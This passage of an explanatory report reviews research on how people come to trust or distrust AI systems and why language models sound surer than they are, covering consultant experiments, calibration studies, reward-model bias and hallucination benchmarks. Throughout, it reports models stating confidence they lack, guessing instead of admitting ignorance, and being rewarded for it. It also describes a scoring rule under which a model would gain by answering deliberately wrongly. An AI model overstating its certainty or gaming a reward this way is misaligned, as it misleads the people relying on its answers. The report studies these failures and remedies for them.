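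In another experiment, participants repeatedly chose whether to give a maths problem to a human or to the AI, and saw whether their choice succeeded. The AI was right 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while humans were right on 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to give easy problems to humans and hard ones to the AI. After 60 choices, 34% of participants whose AI had a name and a human-like manner wanted it to do both easy and hard problems, compared with 15% of those whose AI was presented as a black box. The groups had only about 60 people each, so the size of that effect is uncertain.

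Projection can also make people trust an AI too little. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents and expectant parents useless answers from a parenting chatbot that was usually accurate. Some participants saw answers that misread the question as a person might, while others saw answers that misread it in a way no sensible person would. Although the answers were equally useless, 49% of the first group chose to receive a link to the chatbot afterwards, compared with 39% of the second.

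### Carrying trust from one task to the next

A person may use a chatbot to correct an essay and plan a holiday in the same conversation. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested whether people judge an AI afresh when the task changes. Each of 240 participants used one simulated AI to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures. The experimenters scripted its answers to be right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time on these tasks.

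Participants carried their beliefs about the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher they rated it at the end of one task, their estimate started about 3 points higher on the next. Biswas and colleagues consider this irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That standard seems too strict, since a model that is good at one thing is often good at others. In this experiment, however, the carry-over was misleading because each participant met each level of accuracy once, so a good run on one task meant that the next would probably go worse.

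*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after observing that they aren't.

The same test can also mean different things for a person and for a model. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) discusses "potemkin understanding", a term from Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) for when a model passes one test of a concept but fails another that anyone who understood the concept would find easy. For example, a user who sees a model define "metaphor" correctly will expect it to recognise metaphors in a text, but the model may fail to do so.

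### The consultant experiment

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, first released in 2023, is the best-known evidence that capable professionals can misjudge which tasks AI helps with. The "frontier" is the boundary between tasks where AI improves people's work and tasks where AI makes their work worse. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call it jagged because tasks that seem equally difficult to people can fall on opposite sides.

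The experiment involved 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some with GPT-4, and some with GPT-4 plus a short training in prompting it. About half of them did 18 small tasks to develop and market a new shoe. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the tasks, worked about 25% faster, and received much better grades.

The other half worked on a business case in which they had to recommend the brand with the most growth potential. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interview notes changed the answer. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants recommended the right brand. With GPT-4, 70.6% did, and with GPT-4 plus training, only 60% did, though the gap between the two AI groups could be due to chance. Consultants with GPT-4 alone also spent 18% less time on the case than those without AI, and those with GPT-4 plus training spent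 30% less.

Graders who did not know the right answer rated the recommendations written with AI as more coherent and persuasive, including the wrong ones, so a reader would have had little warning of the errors.

Different consultants did the shoe tasks and the business case, so the experiment doesn't test whether GPT-4's success on the shoe tasks led people to trust it on the case. It does show that consultants did worse with AI on a familiar kind of problem, even though they were free to ignore its output. The drop in accuracy doesn't measure how often AI harms such work, because Dell'Acqua and colleagues designed the case so that GPT-4 would fail. Ethan Mollick, a co-author, says in *Centaurs and Cyborgs* that the team found it hard to devise a task on which skilled people would consistently outperform the AI.

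The results also come from a spring 2023 model. Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that a task may move inside the frontier when a new model comes out. This makes the frontier harder to learn, because a consultant who had mapped it carefully in 2023 would by now be wrong about much of it, probably by trusting AI too little.

### What a flawless record can show

Even on a single kind of task, a user may need a very long record to know how reliable a good system is. If a system is wrong once in 100 cases, and its errors fall at random, about 60% of people who try it 50 times will see no errors (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.6).

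The calculation also works in reverse. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible after 50 flawless answers, one can look for the rate at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{50} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 5.8\%$$

So 50 flawless answers do not rule out an error rate of nearly 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. Dividing 3 by the number of flawless answers gives an approximation of this upper limit. The table gives the exact and approximate limits for runs of different lengths.

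| Flawless answers in a row | Chance of such a run if the system is wrong 1% of the time | Highest error rate still plausible (95% level) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 25.9% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.3% |

Fifty correct answers in a row are still useful evidence that a system is not poor, because a system that is wrong 5% of the time would produce such a run only about 8% of the time. But the run barely helps to tell a good system from an excellent one. A system that is wrong once in 100 cases would produce it 60% of the time, and one that is wrong once in 1,000 would produce it 95% of the time. Over 2,000 uses a year, the first system would make 20 errors on average and the second would make two.

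These figures assume that the user notices every error. If half of the errors go unnoticed, the system that is wrong 1% of the time has about a 78% chance of seeming flawless over 50 answers. Unnoticed errors are a concern with language models because they often guess when they lack the information to answer, and a wrong answer can look much like a right one.

Asking the same question again does not help much either. A language model's responses vary from one attempt to the next, and *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) points out that a prompt that looks safe after a few tries may still fail on a later one. If a model fails on a prompt one time in ten, three tries will all succeed 73% of the time.

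### Complacency

In human-factors research, complacency means checking a reliable system less and so catching a smaller share of the errors it still makes. In their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that complacency arises mainly when other tasks compete for attention. It affects both experts and novices, and practice alone does not remove it.

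Complacency can cancel out an improvement in the system. Suppose a reviewer checks 80% of the answers from a system with a 5% error rate and catches every error in the answers she checks. She misses the errors in the other 20%, so 1% of all answers get through wrong. If her company then buys a system with a 2% error rate, and she relaxes and checks only 20% of its answers, 1.6% of all answers get through wrong.

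Checking less is sometimes reasonable, because checking takes time. If a check takes five minutes and an uncaught error wastes five hours, checking is worthwhile only when the error rate is above one in 60, or about 1.7%. But users often can't tell whether a system's error rate is above that threshold. After 50 answers without an error, the true rate could easily be 0.5% or 4%.

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explains why people are bad at catching a reliable system's rare failures. Even highly motivated people struggle to keep watching for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Operators who no longer do a job by hand also lose the skill they need when the automation fails, and the cases left to them are often the hardest. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment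 in training operators.

She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, but something similar may happen with AI. According to *Centaurs and Cyborgs*, a separate experiment by Dell'Acqua found that recruiters who used high-quality AI became careless and less skilled in their own judgment.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

People may judge an AI by its most impressive results and assume that a model that has solved a difficult problem is unlikely to fail at a simple one. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on current models by building a benchmark of 544 prompts that most people would find easy. The tasks include counting how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

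The benchmark measures consistency by using four closely related versions of each prompt. On a single try, the top five of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time. When they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and all four versions of a prompt, they averaged 86%.

Some drop from single-try to consistent scores is inevitable, because a system that is right on 97% of attempts, with errors scattered at random, will get four in a row right only about 89% of the time. Where the errors fell matters more to a user. If the models had failed only on a few families and handled the rest perfectly, their consistent scores would have stayed close to their single-try scores. But the top five models succeeded at least once in every family. A user who saw one of these successes would have had good reason to expect the model to handle a slightly different version, and would sometimes have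 been wrong.

The benchmark probably overstates how often these models fail at simple questions in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues chose starting prompts that at least one model had got wrong during development. Also, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so someone who asks only about text would see far fewer errors.

The same gap appears in professional work. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on 17 engineering tasks, with five attempts at each. Averaged over the tasks, Claude Opus 5, running in a simple agent program, had an estimated 96.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and a 77.1% chance of succeeding in all three.

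Under the standard formulas for these estimates, the two figures fit only one pattern of results, in which the model solved 13 tasks on all five attempts and the other four on one, two, two and three attempts. An engineer who knew which four tasks were unreliable could check the model's work on them carefully and trust it on the rest, but couldn't tell which work to check from knowing only that the model could solve all 17.

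### When a good record justifies trust

People are often right to trust an AI that has done well so far, because a long record of correct answers is strong evidence against a high error rate. Better models also tend to be more consistent. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 80 percentage points for the least consistent model to under 8 for the most consistent. The alternative to a slightly unreliable AI is usually a person, who also makes mistakes.

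*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) points out that an estimate of reliability is only as good as the inputs the AI was tested on and the reference answers used to check its output. An accountant who has used an AI to copy 300 invoices into a spreadsheet, and found every figure correct against the originals, can reasonably expect an error rate below about 1% on similar invoices. If she only glanced at the results, her evidence is much weaker. The invoice results are also little evidence of how well the AI would interpret a contract, and if the developer has since replaced the model, they are weaker evidence even about invoices.

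People also need to see more correct answers before relying on an AI for tasks where mistakes do more harm. An error rate of 1% hardly matters to someone who has an AI draft emails and reads them before sending. At the same rate, a hospital that used an AI to calculate 10,000 drug doses would get about 100 wrong ones, and a clinician who had seen 50 correct doses would still have no good reason to stop checking.

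More capable models reduce these risks if people keep giving them the same work and checking it as carefully as before. But people may give a better model harder tasks, on which its error rate could be as high as the old model's was on easier ones. They may also check its work less, and the remaining errors may be harder to spot. A lower error rate on a benchmark therefore doesn't guarantee that users will miss fewer errors.

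## Why AI systems sound surer than they should

When people can't check an AI's answer, they may judge it by how it sounds. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that users can mistake polish for reliability. Tone is an unreliable guide because AI systems often sound no less sure when they are more likely to be wrong. Much of this comes from how developers train language models.

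### Internal probabilities and stated confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, these probabilities can easily be read as the model's confidence in each answer. If the model gives "B" a 70% chance of being the next token, its internal confidence in B is 70%.

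The probabilities a model assigns to its words are harder to interpret in ordinary prose. There are many ways to write that Canberra is the capital of Australia, so a model can be sure of the fact and still give each sentence a low probability. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes another problem, which affects models that reason before answering. Such a model usually settles on an answer during its reasoning, so the probability is high by the time it writes the answer out, whether or not the answer is right.

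When a model writes "I'm 90% sure", the "90" is generated text like the rest of the answer and need not match the model's internal probabilities. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) report in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* that models asked to state their confidence tend to give a figure between 80% and 100%. In their tests, GPT-4o answered 96% of college biology questions correctly but only 35% of expert-level chemistry questions. Its stated confidence fell far less than its accuracy, so its expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) rose from 4 percentage points to 49.

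Xu and colleagues also asked models to answer as an expert or as a layman. The models stated higher confidence when answering as experts but were about equally accurate in both roles. This suggests that a model's stated confidence partly imitates how such a person would talk.

### What pretraining teaches

Developers train a chatbot in two main stages. In pretraining, the model, called a base model at the end of this stage, learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it on example conversations and people's preferences and rewarding it for correct answers.

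Pretraining encourages good calibration. For each token, the model's penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that in some context one word follows 70% of the time and another 30%. A model that assigns them 70% and 30% has an average penalty of 0.61. A model that assigns them 90% and 10% has an average penalty of 0.76, because its penalty is large each time the second word appears.

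*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point more generally. If a model's probabilities are systematically too high or too low, rescaling them would reduce the training penalty, so training tends to remove the error. The paper reprints a chart from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which shows that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions as a base model and less so after reinforcement learning (training by reward).

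Kalai and colleagues prove that even a calibrated base model cannot avoid making some things up, especially facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Its error rate on these facts should be at least about the share of them that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

But this doesn't explain why a chatbot sounds sure of a made-up date. A calibrated model that lacks information about a birthday would spread its probability over many dates. The uncertainty would show if someone asked repeatedly, but a user who asks once sees one definite date. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

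### What post-training does to calibration

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six base models with their post-trained versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. It measures confidence by the models' internal probabilities. The table gives results for the base models and for the post-trained models in their normal chat format.

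| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Post-training made every model more accurate but worse calibrated. On average, accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points and calibration error by about 16. Post-training itself caused 13 points of the increase in calibration error, and the chat format caused the rest. In each model family, the larger model's calibration worsened less.

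Studies disagree about whether a post-trained model's internal probabilities or its stated confidence is the better guide. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues in which stated confidence was better calibrated. In their own tests of post-trained models, stated percentages did worse, with an average calibration error of 0.61, compared with 0.29 when they asked the model whether an answer was correct and measured its internal probability of "true". But they asked about all four options for each question, including ones the model would never have chosen, so these errors are probably larger than a user would see.

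### How raters and reward models favour certainty

Post-training has several parts, so the comparison between base and post-trained models can't show which part causes the overconfidence. Preference training may be one cause. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer a person would prefer. They then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

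Developers train chatbots on human preference data, so if the raters dislike hedging, the chatbots will learn to avoid it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined such data and found a bias against text that expresses uncertainty. Raters often can't verify an answer, so they may take a hedge as a sign that the answer is worse.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reward models on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, after adding a randomly chosen confidence score to each answer. When the models compared two copies of the same answer, they consistently rated the copy with high confidence (7 to 10 out of 10) above the one with low confidence (0 to 3), even if the answer was bad. When the worse answer in a pair had high confidence and the better answer had low confidence, the models chose the worse answer much more often than they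 did without the confidence scores.

Leng and colleagues point out that datasets for training reward models rarely contain numerical confidence scores. The reward models may therefore have generalised from how raters reacted to confident and hesitant prose.

Leng and colleagues compared two chatbots before and after preference training, asking each to rate its confidence from 0 to 10 on common-sense questions. The ratings were spread out before the training and bunched near the top afterwards. Both versions of each chatbot had already learned from example conversations, so this is more direct evidence that preference training raised the ratings than a comparison with base models would be.

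Leng and colleagues tried two remedies, the first of which retrains the reward model to reward high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. On a set of school maths problems, this cut one model's calibration error by 6.4 percentage points compared with ordinary preference training and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points.

The second remedy adjusts the reward model's score without changing the model itself. When the chatbot states high confidence in an answer, the adjustment raises the score if the answer scores above the recent average and lowers it if the answer scores below. This also improved calibration. In theory, however, the method gives the chatbot no incentive to state moderate confidence. The adjustment grows linearly with stated confidence, so when an answer is expected to score slightly above average, stating complete certainty would earn the highest expected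 reward.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame a different incentive, benchmark scoring, which would reward guessing even if no rater minded hedging. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its scoring guide, an admission of ignorance could still score lower than a fair answer containing made-up facts.

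They propose to penalise errors and to tell the model the penalty in advance. The instructions would ask it to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, where a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is:

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The expected score is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper gives 2, but its formula gives 3.) If an answer is 60% likely to be right, its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At 80%, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should answer.

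The penalty can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose two models correctly answer the same 70 of 100 questions. On the other 30, Model A responds "I don't know", while Model B guesses and gets six right.

| Penalty for an error | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 76 |
| 1 point (*t* = 0.5) | 70 | 52 |
| 3 points (*t* = 0.75) | 70 | 4 |
| 9 points (*t* = 0.9) | 70 | −140 |

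A developer who compares the models on an ordinary benchmark will choose Model B. Kalai and colleagues therefore doubt that a few specialised tests for made-up answers will change much while the most influential benchmarks still reward guessing. They want the penalties added to the benchmarks developers already compete on.

Stating the threshold matters because the right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the harm it does, which varies with who is using the answer and for what. A good model can adapt to a stated threshold, guessing freely at *t* = 0 and answering sparingly at *t* = 0.9. If the threshold is hidden, the ranking depends on how cautious each model happens to be.

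Access to a search engine reduces made-up answers, but right-or-wrong grading still favours a guess when a search finds nothing useful.

Kalai and colleagues make an argument about incentives, but they didn't test it by training models under different grading rules. Damani and colleagues ran a test close to that.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers often train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which creates the same incentive as right-or-wrong grading. Damani and colleagues had the model state its confidence, *q*, along with its answer, and subtracted a penalty based on the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy. If *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

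$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Suppose the answer has probability *p* of being right. The average reward is then:

$$p - \left[\,p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)\,q^2\,\right] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The second term is zero when *q* equals *p* and reduces the reward otherwise, so the model gets the highest average reward by stating the true probability that its answer is right. If that probability is 60%, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 100% gives 0.20.

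A model scores *p*² on average when it gives an answer that has probability *p* of being right and states *p* as its confidence. Because *p*² grows with *p*, the model scores highest by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated but would score 0.

Some scoring rules lack this property. Damani and colleagues warn against replacing the squared penalty with a logarithmic one, which has no upper limit. Under that rule, a model that gives an answer with a 60% chance of being correct, and honestly states that confidence, would score about −0.07 on average. It would score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer.

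Damani and colleagues compared the two rewards on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In one experiment, they trained it on 20,000 questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets.

| Model | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error, similar questions | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
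|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Trained with right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Trained with confidence reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After training with the right-or-wrong reward, the model's calibration error almost exactly equalled its share of wrong answers (0.37 against 37% in one case, 0.46 against 46% in the other). Its confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. A model that claimed near-total certainty every time would produce both results. Its calibration error fell on questions similar to those it was trained on, but only because it got more of them right. On the other datasets, where its accuracy barely changed, its calibration got worse.

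The confidence reward nearly eliminated the error on similar questions but lowered accuracy by about one point. It also improved discrimination, with an AUROC of 0.69 compared with 0.50, so the stated figures were of some use in identifying which answers to doubt. In a second experiment, on maths problems, calibration error was 0.10 with the confidence reward and 0.26 with the ordinary one.

The improvement only partly carried over to unfamiliar questions, where the error was still large at 0.21. A variant for maths that first showed the model examples of reasoning about uncertainty was better calibrated, but its accuracy on other subjects dropped significantly. Results from such a small model may also not hold for the largest ones.

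*Rewarding Doubt* (2025) applies reinforcement learning only to the model's stated confidence. The model first answers the question, then states its confidence and receives a reward based on both that figure and whether the answer was right. Because the answer is already fixed, the model can't gain by giving a worse one. The method also avoids training on example confidence figures, which would have to be made up because nobody can observe the true probability that a particular answer is right.

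Both methods require questions with known answers, so they are harder to apply to advice or an essay, where it may be unclear what counts as correct.

### Overconfidence in a model's own answers

Models are also surer of an answer when it appears to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question with one of its possible answers, presented either as the model's earlier reply or as part of the user's message. They asked how confident the model was that the answer was correct. Averaged over the six post-trained models, confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own, depending on the measure used. For GPT-5.2, a commercial model, the difference was 8 to 22 points.

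The experimenters did this with all four options for each question, including the wrong ones. The model's confidence in the four should total 100%. It totaled 198% to 315% when the answers appeared to be the model's own, and 135% to 243% when they appeared to come from the user.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would produce the opposite effect. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is good. That would be reasonable if the model had chosen the answer, but here the experimenters had supplied it and attributed it to the model. The effect also appeared on maths problems and other questions without listed options.

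The finding suggests that, as a precaution, a user can present a chatbot's answer as their own and ask how likely it is to be correct, instead of asking the chatbot whether it is sure. This improved calibration without retraining, but the totals above show that the models were still overconfident.

Xu and colleagues found that asking models for their confidence before they answer can also help. They showed models ten questions at a time and asked how many they could answer correctly, then asked for the answers separately. GPT-4o's calibration error on expert-level chemistry fell from 49 points to 16. On easy questions, however, this could make models underconfident. Claude 3 Sonnet's error on college biology rose from 4 points to 17. A single estimate for ten questions also doesn't help a user decide which answers to check.

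### How often current models guess

Current models differ greatly in how readily they admit that they don't know something. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, measures this with a test of factual recall in which models have no search tools and may decline to answer. The firm defines a model's hallucination rate as the share of questions it answers wrongly, rather than declining, out of all those it fails to answer correctly.

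Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). Its October report, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, gave rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

These rates are the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, not among all the answers it gave. Suppose two models each get 60 of 100 questions right. One with a rate of 59% would answer about 24 of the other 40 wrongly and decline 16, so about 28% of the answers it gave would be wrong. One with a rate of 4% would give fewer than two wrong answers, or about 3% of the answers it gave. The rates also don't predict how often users will see a made-up fact, because the questions are difficult and many chatbots can search the web.

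A model can have learned a great deal and still guess at nearly every question it can't answer correctly. Gemini 3 Pro overtook Grok 4 as the most accurate model on a reliability benchmark soon after the test was released in November 2025. It answered 53% of the questions correctly but guessed on 88% of the rest, The Decoder reported in *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

Some developers have since reduced guessing sharply. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the guessing rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. The rate was 59% for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests that newer models don't always guess less, though a change in the test might explain the difference.

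Benchmarks have begun to change too. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now gives avoiding wrong guesses on this test a 5% weight in the firm's overall index. Accuracy on the same test counts for 10%, and at least some of the other tests in the index still give full credit for a lucky guess.

### Would more hedging make answers less useful?

An AI that hedged every answer would be tiresome to use, and users couldn't tell from its hedges which answers to doubt. Declining to answer is also easy if usefulness doesn't matter. On an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%, but a model that refused every question would have scored 0%.

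Even well-chosen abstentions lose some correct answers. In the example of Models A and B, abstaining on 30 questions avoids 24 errors but gives up six right answers. Those six might be worth accepting the errors if errors are easy to catch, such as when a programmer can run the code to check it.

Instead of bluffing or staying silent, a model can give its best guess and say that it is only 20% sure, so the user gets an answer and a reason to check it. It can also be less specific. Kalai and colleagues note that someone unsure of a date could say "Sometime in autumn" instead of naming a day. They accept that numerical confidence sometimes sounds unnatural, and say that a model can also convey uncertainty by hedging, leaving out doubtful details or asking questions.

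How much caution is best depends on how much harm errors do, as two leading models illustrate. Artificial Analysis also publishes an index that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. On its current leaderboard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but an index score of 46, while Gemini 4 Carbon leads the index with 54. If the index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its description suggests, Fable 5.1 gave about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. On the same assumption, Carbon's score and its 11% hallucination rate imply about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones.

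Someone who can spot errors at no cost would get more from Fable 5.1, with its nine extra right answers. If each error did as much harm as a right answer did good, Carbon would be the better choice. If each error did nine times as much harm, Carbon would still be worth using, with a net score of about 18, while Fable 5.1 would score about −130 and do more harm than good. (Either model might abstain more often if someone told it that errors were so costly.)

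Gemini 4 Argon guesses the least, but it isn't among the top three on the index. On the same assumption, it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

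## How people read an AI's expressed confidence

People who can't check an AI's answer may judge it by its tone, a stated percentage, a hedge such as "I think", the length of the explanation or how smoothly it reads. They respond to these cues even when the cues have little to do with whether the answer is right.

### Percentages and labels

People disagree about what a confidence percentage measures. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about designs with labels such as "85% confidence". Some took the figure as the probability that the answer was correct. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that a chatbot showing high confidence had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several people switched between interpretations during the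 interview.

Warren and colleagues then showed each of 5,151 American adults one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or a drug dose. Most screenshots showed high or low confidence through a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a phrase. The experimenters assigned these expressions of confidence at random, so they did not indicate whether the answer was right.

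People rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. The confidence indicator affected ratings about as much as whether the chatbot was right. Both effects were small, perhaps because each person saw only one answer and couldn't compare confidence levels.

### Hedges and plain statements

Wording has a much larger effect when people see many answers and have little else to go on. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, 25 people each saw 106 questions about obscure capital cities and only the first words of an AI's reply to each, such as "I'm certain it's...". They chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer later. They relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time when the wording was confident, and chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time when it was hedged.

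They also relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time when the reply was a plain statement, such as "The answer is...". Language models rarely mention their confidence unless someone asks, and a model that expresses no doubt will seem sure, whatever its internal probabilities are.

People can learn to correct for an overconfident AI, as the experiment with coloured dots showed, but a few early errors can have lasting effects. In a version of the capitals task with feedback, one group's AI gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 questions. On the questions where its wording was accurate, this group scored 86%, compared with 98% for a group whose AI had instead hedged five correct answers.

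### What models know and what people think they know

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of a model's internal confidence reaches its users. It later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and the researchers took the probability each model gave to its chosen option as its confidence. GPT-4o answered trivia questions and then judged whether each answer was true. Its confidence was the probability it gave to "true".

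Each model also explained its answers. Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations, but not its internal confidence. They then estimated the probability that each answer was correct. In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. In the second, 179 people read explanations that varied in length and in how much confidence they expressed.

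The table compares the models' own confidence with people's estimates. The "matched" columns show results for wording that fitted the model's confidence, as described below.

| Model | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, people | Calibration error, people (matched) | AUROC, model | AUROC, people | AUROC, people (matched) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
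| PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

Steyvers and colleagues define the calibration gap as the difference between a model's calibration error and people's. The gap was large on the multiple-choice questions, mostly because people overestimated the models' accuracy, and small on the trivia questions.

The discrimination gap, the same comparison for AUROC, was large for all three models. People rated a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 60% of the time. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better, but the explanations conveyed little of that information to readers. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the answers.

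People probably overestimate models less in ordinary use than they did in the study. The researchers chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. On a larger sample of the trivia questions, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time.

### Length, tone and fluency

The second experiment used explanations of three lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure".

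People thought answers with longer explanations were more likely to be right, but the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people read the explanations superficially and used length as a cue.

The evidence on whether length affects how well people catch errors is weaker. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people to judge an AI's answers to 15 critical-thinking questions. The researchers had made the conclusion wrong in seven of the answers but left the reasoning intact. People correctly rejected an estimated 54% of the wrong answers of medium length, compared with 25% of short ones and 31% of long ones. But each length had only two or three wrong answers on average,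 so the differences may reflect the particular questions. More strikingly, people missed most of the errors even though the reasoning above them was sound.

A confident tone may also make people less critical. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one example of a model's reasoning about whether something was morally acceptable. Most examples contained a planted flaw, and the researchers varied the tone with words such as "might" and "definitely". When the tone was hedged, 50.4% of people said the reasoning contained an error, compared with 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident.

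Yet tone hardly affected how much people said they trusted the model, with average ratings between 2.56 and 2.70 out of 7, so a study that measured only trust would have missed the effect. But the percentages appear to include people who read sound reasoning, so part of the decline may be due to fewer false alarms.

Flaws that don't disrupt the text are also harder to notice. In the same experiment, 69% of people reported an error when the reasoning contradicted itself and 66% when it included a made-up detail, but only 39% did when it skipped a necessary step. About 16% of people whose example had no planted flaw also reported an error. Some readers may have thought the missing step was too obvious to state. People who missed a flaw trusted the model almost as much as those who had read sound reasoning.

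### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

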